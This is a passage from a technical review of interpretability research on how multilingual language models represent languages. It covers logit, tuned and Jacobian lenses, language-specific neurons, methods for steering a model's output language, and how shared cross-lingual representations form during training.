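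When the answer was in Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers used English, Swallow's used a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's used mostly Japanese. In the repetition and gap-filling tasks, LLM-jp assigned almost no probability to English at any layer.

The three models were also tested in French and Chinese, which made up at most a small part of their training data. Llama 2's intermediate layers again favoured English words, while Swallow's favoured words from both of its main languages, with English ahead. LLM-jp's favoured Japanese words when the answer was in Chinese and English words when it was in French, so the pivot language can depend on the output language within one model. Harrasse and colleagues found that features become more multilingual in the middle layers even when English is only 20% of the training text, so sharing features across languages doesn't require English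 to dominate that text.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at questions whose answers differ between cultures. They asked in Japanese which month the new school term starts in Japan. The right answer is April, the fourth month. In Llama 2's intermediate layers, the lens favoured "nine", for September, when American schools usually start. It favoured "four" only in the later layers. "Nine" appeared at just one layer in Swallow and at none in LLM-jp.

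This lean is more worrying than "flower" appearing before "花", because September and April are different answers, not translations of each other. It suggests that a model can start from assumptions common in its main training language and correct them later. But the evidence is a single illustrated question, and the researchers did not change the state to test whether "nine" influenced the output. Llama 2 may have represented the fact about Japan all along in a form that the lens could not read.

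### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the antonym circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, take a position between the two sides. They regard the features in the middle layers as genuinely multilingual, but find that English has the most direct path to the output. The features for large size connect more strongly to the English word "big" than to its French or Chinese equivalents. To produce the French word "grand", the model relies more on additional features that combine the concept with the output language.

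This arrangement could produce the English phase in the logit lens even if the concept itself isn't specific to any language. The lens skips the remaining layers, including those where features for French or Chinese output would take effect. It therefore shows something closer to a default, the word the model would produce if the remaining layers changed nothing.

Other experiments also suggest that models default to English when information about the output language is weak or mixed. Qian and Scherrer found that states copied from the earlier layers of Gemma 3 mostly pushed the output towards English. Schut and colleagues mixed the internal states for the same question about a capital city in two languages. If concept and language are separate parts of a state, as the averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues suggests, mixing should preserve the fact and change only the language of the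 answer. The results roughly matched this prediction, with accuracy usually between the levels for the two languages. When one of the languages was English, the models answered in English more often than in the other language.

### Three readings of the same state

Most of the evidence for a pivot depends on the logit lens. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (September 2026), Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut asked whether other methods give the same result. They applied three methods to the same internal states, covering up to 12 models and 27 languages. Each method gives every candidate language a share, and the shares add up to 100%.

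The logit lens works as before. The tuned lens adds a learned adjustment, because the directions that carry a meaning can change between an early layer and the last one:

P(token at layer j) = softmax(U · norm(A · h + b))

For each layer, the researchers trained the matrix A and the vector b on text in 27 languages, so that the adjusted state would match the state at the final layer. Both lenses produce words, which must then be assigned to languages. For word tasks, Bayazit and colleagues added up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin the right answer in each language. For ordinary text, they had the model generate a short continuation from the intermediate state and ran a language identification program on it.

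The geometric probe does not produce words. At each layer, the researchers took states from up to 100 prompts in each language and fitted a Gaussian distribution to them, which describes where that language's states usually lie and how widely they spread. For a new state h:

share of a language = density of its distribution at h / sum of the densities for all languages

In the word tasks, English was a strong competitor in Llama-2-7B even when the model translated between two other languages. It was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. These results fit the earlier studies.

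The methods gave different results on ordinary text (882 exam questions in ten languages other than English). In the third quarter of the layers, the logit lens gave English a much larger share than the geometric probe did, and the geometric probe gave more to the language of the question. The gap was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B. The tuned lens also favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, the lenses and the geometric probe gave English little weight, but the geometric probe sometimes gave more weight to a third language than to the language of the question.

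Extending the two-number example shows how the logit lens can give an English word for a state that a geometric probe classifies as French. For the state (2, −0.2), the logit lens gives "big". Suppose each state also has a third number, which the output vectors ignore and which is usually about 3 after a French prompt and about 0 after an English one. The state (2, −0.2, 3) is then close to other states from French prompts, so the geometric probe classifies it as French, while the logit lens still gives "big". Both readings are accurate, because the probe identifies the language of the prompt and the lens identifies the word the model would produce if it stopped there.

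| Method | What counts as evidence of a language | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Words that the output step already favours | It misses whatever doesn't affect the next word, and is unreliable in early layers |
| Tuned lens | Words that the state predicts for the end of the computation | Its training can replace an English intermediate word with the final one |
| Geometric probe | Closeness to states from prompts in a known language | It may respond to script or tokenization, and closeness doesn't show what the model uses |

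Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output, which can hide a detour through English in the middle layers. Tuned-lens readings that favour the prompt language are therefore weak evidence against an English pivot.

Decoding into words doesn't fully explain the lean towards English. The geometric probe also placed some of Llama 2's states closest to English, and it found a pronounced but temporary move towards English in Aya-23. But in Apertus, almost all the moves away from the prompt language were to languages other than English, and in OLMo-2, the states of different languages stayed clearly apart through nearly all the layers. A general claim that "language models think in English" would be wrong for at least some of these models, whichever method one trusts.

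Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, to increase the lean towards English, because its data is often less multilingual. They found little systematic change, and the subject of the exam questions also made little difference. They could not determine which method is right, since nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, and they did not change any internal states to test the effect on the output. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

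### Reasoning before the words

One way to avoid the problem of English words is to look for an answer that is the same in every language. Liu, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), using mathematics problems whose answers are numbers. They studied latent reasoning, which is computation inside the model that it hasn't written down. They worked in 11 languages, mainly with three versions of DeepSeek-R1 that have 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

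They made each model reason in the language of the problem, cut the written reasoning off at some point, and asked for the answer immediately. A right answer may still come from copying if the model has already written the number, so their score discounts those cases:

latent reasoning score = average over all cut-off points of accuracy · (1 − share of correct cases where the answer was already written)

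If a model is right 60% of the time after half its reasoning, and it had already written the answer in a quarter of those cases, that point contributes 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.45.

On school problems, the models got about a fifth of the answers right in languages such as English, French and Chinese before writing any reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems, the English score fell to 0.06, and the others were no higher. Some of the early answers came from memory. When the researchers changed a number in a problem that the model had solved without reasoning, it still gave the old answer in roughly 30% of cases, although about a tenth of the changes did not affect the right answer.

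Liu and colleagues then used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct number through the layers. For a given model, the curves were very similar in all 11 languages, including those in which the model was often wrong. This suggests that the layers play similar roles whatever the language. It doesn't show that the processing happens in English, because a number like 18 doesn't belong to any one language.

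Their evidence for that claim is the cosine similarity between each language's states and the corresponding English states. Similarity was highest for languages with a lot of training text, including Russian and Chinese, which use other scripts. German states stayed close to English even when the model got the problem wrong, so the closeness did not depend on reaching the same correct answer. Thai states were closer to English when the answer was right. Swahili states were less close to English whether the answer was right or wrong, and relatively closer to other languages.

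Liu and colleagues interpret this as an English-centred pathway that languages with more training text follow more closely. The evidence is correlational, and states for two translations of a problem can be close because they represent the same problem or because all states at that layer are similar. If the interpretation is right, the model uses shared processing less for Swahili than for German.

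### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a lens that depends on cause and effect. The researchers wanted to know what a state at a given layer tends to make the model write, now or later. They calculated how a tiny change to the state would alter the final-layer states at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

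J = average of (change in a final-layer state / change in h)

P(token at layer j) = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

J is a matrix because each number in h can affect every number in the final state. The formula is the logit lens when there is no adjustment, so that J · h = h. The tuned lens learns its adjustment by matching the model's final output, and the researchers found that it tends to show the final answer early and miss the steps before it.

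The researchers mostly used English prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but one example asks in Chinese for the opposite of "小" ("small"). In the middle layers, the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" appeared alongside the Chinese answer, "大" ("big"). The researchers then swapped the parts of the model's state along the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and Claude's answer changed from "大" to "长" ("long").

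The directions that the lens labels with English words therefore helped determine a Chinese answer. It is less certain whether the directions themselves are English. He, Shen and colleagues showed in *Sparse Readout Prism* (September 2026) that the labels depend on the text used to calculate J. They made separate Jacobian lenses from English and Chinese text and applied both to the same states in Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top words for every prompt, while two lenses made from different samples of the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, disagreement between an English and a German lens reached 87%.

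He and colleagues also broke the output vectors down into a smaller set of features that several words share, much as a sparse autoencoder does with internal states. At one layer of the Qwen model, the same feature contributed most to the top word of both lenses in 81% of prompts, and the figure for English and Chinese in Ministral reached 78%. The lenses often detected the same content but labelled it in different languages. "Big" in the Claude example may likewise be an English label from one lens for a concept that Chinese and English share. The exchange experiment still shows that the concept matters, but can't show that Claude was thinking in English.

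*Verbalizable Representations* also examined the model's information about which language it is reading. Claude read eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the directions for the words "Spanish" and "French" while Claude processed a question about it. Claude then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency used before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote in Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence had been inserted.

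Claude therefore has some information about the language that can change the content of an answer, and other information that keeps its writing in the right language. The questions about authors and currencies explicitly depended on the language of the passage, but moral dilemmas normally don't depend on the language they are written in. If Claude also uses the first kind of information to judge a dilemma, a Spanish prompt could change its verdict well before it chooses any Spanish words.

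## The components that belong to one language

A model needs language-specific processing for more than keeping a reply in the right language, as Claude did with the Spanish passages. It also has to detect the language it is reading, since "pain" means bread in French and suffering in English. It has to combine word pieces into meanings and, when it writes, choose words and grammar that belong to the output language.

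The language-detecting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are one example of language-specific processing, but most studies of it examine single neurons. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP that takes a value at every token.

### An entropy score for neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the score that most later studies use or try to improve on, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They count a neuron as active on a token if its value is above zero. For each language, they measure the share p of tokens on which the neuron is active. They then divide by the total, so that the results for all languages add up to 1, and take the entropy:

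q(language) = p(language) / sum of p over all languages

LAPE = −(sum of q · log q over all languages)

This is the entropy behind Harrasse and colleagues' multilingual score, without the final division. Two invented neurons and three languages show how it works:

| | French | English | Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A: p | 72% | 4% | 4% | |
| Neuron A: q | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
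| Neuron B: p | 60% | 50% | 40% | |
| Neuron B: q | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.09 |

For neuron A, the French term contributes 0.09 and the other two contribute 0.15 each, for a score of about 0.39. Neuron B's score is close to the maximum for three languages, which is log 3, or about 1.10. A low score means that the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages, so A would count as a French neuron and B would not.

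The score doesn't depend on how active a neuron is overall. If A were active on only 0.72%, 0.04% and 0.04% of tokens, it would still score 0.39. Tang and colleagues therefore require a minimum level of activity in at least one language, in addition to a score in the lowest 1%. In Llama 2 70B, the minimum was 51.5% of tokens.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE depends heavily on these cut-offs, so counts from different studies are hard to compare. The label "language-specific" is also loose. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still qualifies if its score is low enough.

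Tang and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B on Wikipedia text in seven languages and classified about 23,000 of its 2.29 million neurons as language-specific. English had only 836, while each of the other six languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,000. The researchers suggest that the model needs fewer of these neurons for English because English dominates its training.

They then set the neurons for one language to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. Switching off the French neurons lowered the score for French answers from 4.19 to 2.50, while switching off random neurons left it at 4.22. The score for Chinese answers fell less, from 4.30 to 3.69, but the score for Spanish answers fell from 3.51 to 2.29, so many "French" neurons seem to serve both French and Spanish. When the researchers switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese and asked the model to describe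 reaching the top of Everest, it wrote a jumble of Traditional Chinese characters and English.

Other groups found large effects from changing very few neurons. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) changed less than 1% of a model's neurons and drastically altered how likely it was to write in a given language. *How do large language models handle multilingualism* (2024) reports that switching off 0.13% of neurons could cut performance on a multilingual summarisation task by 99%.

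### Where the neurons are

In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the second layer contained about 7,000 language-specific neurons. Layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and the number then rose until each of the last four layers had more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues interpret this as the model converting text into a shared space and then back into words. The late rise is consistent with Wendler and colleagues' logit-lens results for the same model.

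Li and Yanaka (2026), in *NeuronMoE*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B with a different method. For each neuron, they ranked text samples by how strongly the neuron responded and checked whether samples in one language ranked highest. Layer 0 had 342 neurons specific to English or Greek, and layer 10 had 7.

The early cluster doesn't appear in every analysis. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for changing a model's output language, reports that LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lie mostly in layers 24 to 28 of 32. The studies differ in model, languages and thresholds, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. In all of the studies, the late layers contain many such neurons.

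The middle layers also contain information about language. The counts show only where MLP neurons add this information to the residual stream, where it can persist. In the *CLaS-Bench* analysis, a simple classifier could identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, well before the layers that contain most of the language-specific neurons.

### Neurons that a language needs

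A neuron can be active mainly in Vietnamese without the model needing it for Vietnamese. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore looked for neurons that contribute to the model's output in one language and tested whether removing them hurt performance most in that language.

They began with relevance propagation, a method that starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons that produced it. This gives each neuron a relevance value R for each text. Le and Li then calculated the kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few texts have values far from the average:

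kurtosis = average of (R − mean of R)⁴ / (standard deviation of R)⁴

The researchers guessed which neurons matter for one language by selecting those with high kurtosis in that language and low kurtosis in the others. To test the guess, they set these neurons to zero and gave Llama 2 7B multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese.

| Neurons switched off | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
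|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| English, chosen by CRANE | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese, chosen by CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Removing the LAPE neurons for Vietnamese did not lower the Vietnamese score, but removing the CRANE neurons lowered it to about chance. Removing the CRANE neurons also lowered the English score by more than 10 points, so the model uses many of them for English too. Le and Li call these neurons selective but not exclusive.

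Their method worked poorly for Chinese. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese test score by 1.6 points, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 3. Removing the Chinese neurons also reduced performance in Vietnamese more than in Chinese. The three tests have different questions, so score drops on them are not directly comparable.

Le and Li also switched off the same neurons in the chat version of Llama 2, without searching again. The Vietnamese score fell from 40.7% to 28.7%, while the English score fell only from 47.2% to 44.3%. So at least some of the neurons the model needs for Vietnamese kept their role through the training that turned it into an assistant.

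### More than on or off

LAPE records only whether a neuron's value is above zero. A neuron whose value is usually near 1 in English and near 3 in French would count as fully active in both, although its value gives the language away. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full range of values. For two languages, it measures how much their distributions overlap:

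overlap = sum over all values of the smaller of the two frequencies

Suppose a neuron's value is low 80% of the time and medium 20% of the time in English, but medium 30% of the time and high 70% of the time in French. The two distributions share only the medium range, where the smaller frequency is 20%, so their overlap is 0.2. The researchers split the languages into two groups with as little overlap between them as possible, and assign the neuron to the smaller group. They keep the neuron only if each language in one group has a low overlap with each language in the other.

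Researchers tested language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by replacing each one's value with its average in the other languages and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Per neuron, the damage to the target language was greater than for neurons chosen by LAPE, another method of finding language-specific neurons. It was 4.9 times as large on Wikipedia text and 5.4 times as large on a set of translated sentences. Other languages were almost unaffected. As a control, they changed the values of random neurons in the same layers by a comparable amount, which had about 1% of the effect and harmed all languages equally.

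The loss was smaller when the model had to answer questions. On a reading test, changing the neurons for a language lowered average accuracy in that language by 4.9 points, from 47%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept most of its ability to understand what it read. On school mathematics, accuracy fell by 9.4 points.

The method also found English neurons that LAPE can't detect. In Llama, a neuron's value can be slightly negative, and roughly two thirds of the English neurons had a negative average on English text. LAPE treats these neurons as inactive, which may partly explain the low count of English neurons in Llama 2.

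Switching the output from English to another language seems to depend partly on different neurons than switching it into English. When the researchers tried to switch out of English, changing the negative English neurons worked 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the positive ones and 1% for the neurons chosen by LAPE. When they tried to switch into English, changing either the positive neurons or the LAPE neurons worked more than 95% of the time, and changing the negative ones worked 71%.

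### Language or script

In this analysis, 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with at least one other language, most often Japanese. Changing the neurons that Chinese and Japanese share damaged the model's performance in both languages. Tang and colleagues had also found that the two languages share about 25% of their neurons, and suggested that this is because they have written characters in common.

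*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) tested whether such neurons respond to a language or to its script. The researchers took the same sentences in their usual script and in Latin letters, as when "नमस्ते" becomes "namaste", and used LAPE to find the neurons and sparse autoencoder features for each version. If these units represented Hindi as a language, the two sets should be nearly the same. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap for languages with non-Latin scripts was typically below 0.3. The overlap between the romanised text and English was close to zero, so the model was not treating romanised Hindi as English.

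Shuffling the words in each sentence made much less difference. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the overlap between the units for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. The units seem to depend mostly on which characters and tokens are present, and much less on grammar. The split between scripts persisted in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, although these understood romanised text better.

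However, the units that mattered most when a model generated text were those that stayed the same under such changes. Many script-specific units may therefore be good markers of the input but have little effect on the output. The finding also matters for research on values, because comparing English with Hindi usually changes the script as well as the language. A prompt in romanised Hindi could help separate the two.

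### What sets the output language

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for a single neuron that controls the output language and found none. They repeated the antonym study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with six words in nine languages, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They found hundreds of neurons whose contribution strongly indicated the language of the prompt. These were spread through the model, with a large peak in the final layers.

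Automatic descriptions of these neurons suggest narrower roles. One responds to Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes, another to French connecting words, and a third to Italian forms of "to be" and auxiliary verbs. Arora and colleagues suggest that each may handle one task in writing a language, such as producing a particular part of speech. The descriptions are often vague or wrong, so this reading is plausible but not established.

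A direction that combines many neurons can switch a model's output language, which a single neuron can't. *CLaS-Bench* reports that Chou and colleagues (2025) moved the output to the intended language up to 90% of the time by changing one such direction, a sparse autoencoder feature in the middle to late layers.

A model can also solve a problem and then answer in the wrong language. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3-32B on exam questions in six languages. When the instructions were in the same language as the question, accuracy was 52% and 45% of replies were in that language. With English instructions, accuracy rose to 61%, but only 8% of replies were in the language of the question. English instructions arguably leave the expected reply language unclear, but more than half of the replies were in another language even when the instructions and question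 were in the same one.

The researchers then retrained only the final layers, which hold 3 to 5% of the parameters. Over 98% of replies were in the intended language, about the same as after retraining the whole model, and accuracy did not fall. This is good evidence that late layers can control the output language without impairing the model's ability to solve the problem. It doesn't show that only late layers determine the language. In the patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues, the state at the last position already determined the output language before it contained the concept.

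*CLaS-Bench* compares eight ways to change the output language. Its researchers translated 70 open questions into 32 languages and tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in each language, whatever language the question was in. They measured the share F of answers in the right language and had another model rate the relevance R of each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 2 · F · R / (F + R)

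If every answer is in the right language but average relevance is only 0.5, the score is 0.67, or 67 on the scale of 100 used here:

| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Adds the difference between average states in the two languages | 84.5 |
| LAPE neurons | Activates the neurons of the target language and switches off others | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | Adds a sentence such as "Respond in German" | 67.7 |
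| Instruction in the target language | Adds the same sentence in German | 67.3 |
| Classifier direction | Adds a direction that a classifier uses to recognise the language | 48.6 |
| Difference of means in a sparse autoencoder | Changes features, then converts them back into a state | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Adds the direction that best separates the language from others | 23.6 |
| Principal components | Adds a direction along which states in the language vary most | 15.1 |

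The simple steering vector from the first section worked best, and two methods built to separate languages did much worse. A direction that identifies a language well is evidently not always good for getting the model to produce it.

The lead over plain instructions calls for some caution, because the researchers report each steering method at its best settings, while the instructions were one fixed sentence. Instructions also failed almost completely when the target was English, scoring 7.1, because the model tended to keep to the language of the question. This failure explains little of the gap, since leaving out English as a target would raise the average for instructions written in English only to about 70.

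Steering was weak in several low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data. The difference of means scored 8.5 in Tibetan and 15.6 in Maltese, while an instruction in English scored 33.5 and 68.7. Steering worked in early layers with a small push, but a strong push made the answers incoherent. In late layers it needed a stronger push and did less harm to the answers, which suggests that information about the output language is easier to change separately there.

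### Attitudes that these tests would miss

Tang and colleagues assumed that language-specific regions handle vocabulary, grammar and idioms, while shared regions hold general knowledge. Their experiments support the first part of this assumption, because switching off a language's neurons damages the model's writing in that language. They did not test whether the same neurons also carry attitudes. This is plausible, since choosing between "tu" and "vous" in French already expresses a relationship with the reader.

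The later studies measure how well a model predicts text, answers factual questions or keeps to a language. *CLaS-Bench* includes opinion questions, such as whether humanity has a moral duty to explore space or should solve Earth's problems first, but it scores answers only on their language and relevance. If steering a model from English to Korean also changed its answer from yes to no, the score would be the same.

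The steering vectors would allow a more direct test of whether the parts that control language also affect what a model favours. An experimenter could give a model the paternity-test story in English, use the vectors to make it reply in Chinese, and see whether its verdict changes. These studies did not compare opinions in this way, so they leave the question open.

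## How shared representations form during training

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a language model might represent "flower" and "fleur" in the same way, even though its training goal, predicting the next token, doesn't explicitly reward this. A model has a limited number of parameters, and one representation of flowers for every language uses fewer of them than a separate one for each. Texts in different languages also describe much the same world. And words with the same meaning tend to appear in similar contexts. For example, "flower" and "fleur" both often appear near words for gardens and colours.

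### Testing the causes in small models

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested these ideas on BERT models small enough to train in under 40 minutes. The training text was an easy-to-read English New Testament. The second language was "Fake-English", a copy of the same text in which every token has a new number, so the two languages have identical grammar and no vocabulary in common. The researchers then measured how often a word or sentence could be matched with its counterpart by comparing vectors, at the input (layer 0) and at layer 8:

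score = (words at layer 0 + words at layer 8 + sentences at layer 0 + sentences at layer 8) / 4

For the standard model the four values were 0.88, 0.79, 0.16 and 0.97, which gives 0.70. The researchers then changed the set-up:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Much larger model | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 |
| Larger model and separate position vectors | 0.01 |
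| A different half of the text for each language | 0.25 |
| Reversed word order in Fake-English | 0.01 |

Extra capacity alone did little to reduce sharing between the languages, so limited capacity can't be the whole explanation for it. But when the languages also had separate position vectors, which encode each word's place in the sentence, the larger model kept the languages almost completely apart while still fitting its training text well. Reversing the word order had the same effect, even though every word keeps the same neighbours. However, an exact reversal is an extreme case.

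The result for different halves of the text is harder to interpret, because the model also had half as much text in each language. Wu and colleagues, who worked with larger models, found that similar subject matter played only a minor role.

If limited capacity matters, a model might learn each language separately at first and merge the representations later. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found signs of this in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model whose developers released several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). For each language and each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they identified the 500 neurons that best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. The sets for different languages became more alike during training, mostly in the middle layers, until any two languages shared about a sixth of these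 neurons.

The researchers also set the "earthquake" neurons found with Spanish text to their typical values and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000 of training, the model wrote mostly in Spanish, but at step 400,000 it wrote mostly in English, still about earthquakes. The later neurons seem to represent the concept independently of language, and the model may write in English simply because that is its default.

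### EuroLLM at 26 points in training

Körner and colleagues found less evidence of a separate early stage. They repeated their "moulin" experiment on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens. For most of the training, English made up half of the text, Spanish and French about 6% each, and Estonian and Finnish about 1% each. The 256 pairs of nouns in the test included abstract ones such as "poverty", which earlier patching studies had mostly avoided.

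The researchers compared two kinds of inserted state. The mixed state was an average over translation prompts in many languages other than English, and the English state came from a prompt in which the model only had to copy an English word. If the model had first built its concepts in English, the English state should have worked clearly better at early checkpoints. It did work better early on when the output was English, but not by much. When the output was Chinese or Russian, the mixed state did at least as well throughout.

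Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early and become more precise later. However, the first EuroLLM checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, so a short language-specific stage could already have ended. The BLOOM study also examined individual neurons, while Körner and colleagues examined whole states, which can carry the same concept even when different neurons contribute to it.

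The model could use a shared concept better in some output languages than in others. Compared with ordinary translation, patching helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian, the same order as their shares of the training text. The input language mattered much less, probably because the inserted state bypasses the layers that interpret the input. A model can therefore represent a shared concept well and still be poor at expressing it in Russian.

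For the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers switched from translations that mostly involved English to sentences translated among many languages. Translation then improved, particularly for languages with less training text, such as Polish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues suggest that the new translations helped align these languages. But the share of high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, rose from 9% to 34% at the same time, so the cause is uncertain.

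Native speakers also checked the model's answers by hand and found that some apparent gains from patching did not reflect better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model answered "avocado" without patching and the expected "attorney" with it. Patching also changed its translation of the Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow". For the French "tour", the unpatched model copied the word, while the patched model wrote "tower".

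Averaging explains these changes. Most languages have different words for lawyers and avocados, so a state averaged over many languages keeps only the meaning they share. The score goes up because the model uses a different sense, although it may already have represented both. The same effect may also explain part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found when they averaged states across languages.

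### Choosing the mixture of languages

Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models on text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They also trained a model on equal amounts of those four languages and no English.

They examined each model with a cross-layer transcoder, the tool that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude. Each feature in a transcoder reads the vector h that enters the MLP at one layer, and can contribute to the output of that MLP and of all later ones:

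features at layer k = ReLU(E · h + b)

estimated MLP output at layer m = c + sum of (D · features at layer k) over all layers k up to m

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices E and D and the vectors b and c are learned, with a different D for each pair of layers. Since one feature can act on many layers, a diagram of the computation needs fewer features than if each layer had its own set.

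The model without English showed the same rise and fall in multilingual features as the others, with the peak at layers 5 and 6, so sharing in the middle layers doesn't require English. Harrasse and colleagues call the pattern a property of the architecture, although their 4-layer models lacked it.

The output language depended largely on a few features in the last layers. Each was active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in its language, and received information about the language from early features and from the tokens. When the researchers switched off these features for one language and added those for another, words in the new language rose in the model's ranking, but making the right word come first usually took further changes. English had fewer such features than the other languages, which fits the idea that it is the default output.

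The mixture of languages in the training data did affect how well a language could use the shared features. The Arabic version of "The opposite of 'men' is" activated a group of features for men and women in the models trained on 50% English or less, but not in the model trained on 90% English. Adding the missing group to that model produced the right answer.

Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between features specific to other languages and features specific to English rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English grew. This figure is hard to interpret because they count a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language, and almost no feature could meet that condition for two languages.

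These models are very small, with about 178 million parameters in the 12-layer version and 69 million in the 4-layer one. The transcoders worked on sequences of only 16 tokens, and the prompts were simple, such as lists of weekdays or seasons to complete. Even the largest model examined, Llama-3.2-1B, is small. A moral dilemma several paragraphs long may involve processing that none of these tests would reveal.

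### Models that each learned one language

All of these models learned their languages together. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, asked whether this is necessary for shared representations to form. They used models that each learned a single language from separate text and shared no parameters. The main models had 125 million parameters each.

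Two such models could arrange concepts in the same way but along different axes. Suppose an English model has "big" at (2, 0), "small" at (−2, 0) and "hot" at (0, 2), while a German model has "groß" at (0, 2), "klein" at (0, −2) and "heiß" at (−2, 0). No word is in the same place as its translation, but a quarter turn moves all three English words onto their German counterparts. Zhou and colleagues looked for the best such rotation W for each pair of models and each layer, using translated sentences:

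W = the rotation that minimises the sum of |W · x − y|² over all sentence pairs

Here x is the vector for a sentence in one model, and y is the vector for its translation in the other. A rotation (or reflection, which the method also allows) leaves all distances and angles unchanged, so it can't force two differently arranged sets of vectors to match. In the final layer, the rotations led to the right translation for 89% of new sentences, compared with 0.2% without them.

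The researchers used capital cities to test whether a model could use a rotated state. For example, they might take the English model's state at "France" in "The capital of France is", rotate it, and insert it into the German model at the name of a different country. In 85% of cases, this made the inserted country's capital more likely as the German model's next word. States from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random states in about 50%. Across five target languages, including Japanese and Chinese, rotated English states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases.

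Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the German model's prediction, but their score counts any rise in the probability of the new answer, so chance is 50% and "Paris" may not have become the model's first choice. Still, the effect is well above chance. Stray English in the training text is unlikely to explain it, because at most 0.1% of the sampled lines in the main non-English corpora were English.

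Limited capacity can't have made these models similar, because each had to fit only one language. Similar patterns in the texts must have been enough to produce similar arrangements. The match was closer for languages with similar syntax, and it improved with more training text. But the 0.2% figure shows that a similar arrangement doesn't put translations in the same place. A multilingual model has to align its languages without a researcher's rotation, and shared parameters may cause it to do so. That would fit Dufter and Schütze's results, in which a larger model with separate position vectors learned both languages well but did not align them.

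### What a second language does to English

Another study from August 2026, *Double Trouble*, emphasises the differences that remain. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters, including some that learned only English and others that learned English alongside one of eight other languages. They then asked whether the second language changed how a model represents English words.

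They used the same kind of rotation to align each pair of models on 3,000 common English words. Then they tested 1,000 other English concepts on 50 contrasts, such as red and white or individualism and collectivism. For example, "wedding dress" might lie closer to "white" in one model than in another. For each contrast, they calculated:

disagreement = average over all concepts of |position in model A − position in model B|

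Two English-only models also disagree if they start training from different random numbers, so the researchers subtracted that amount:

added difference = disagreement between an English-only and a bilingual model − average disagreement between two English-only models

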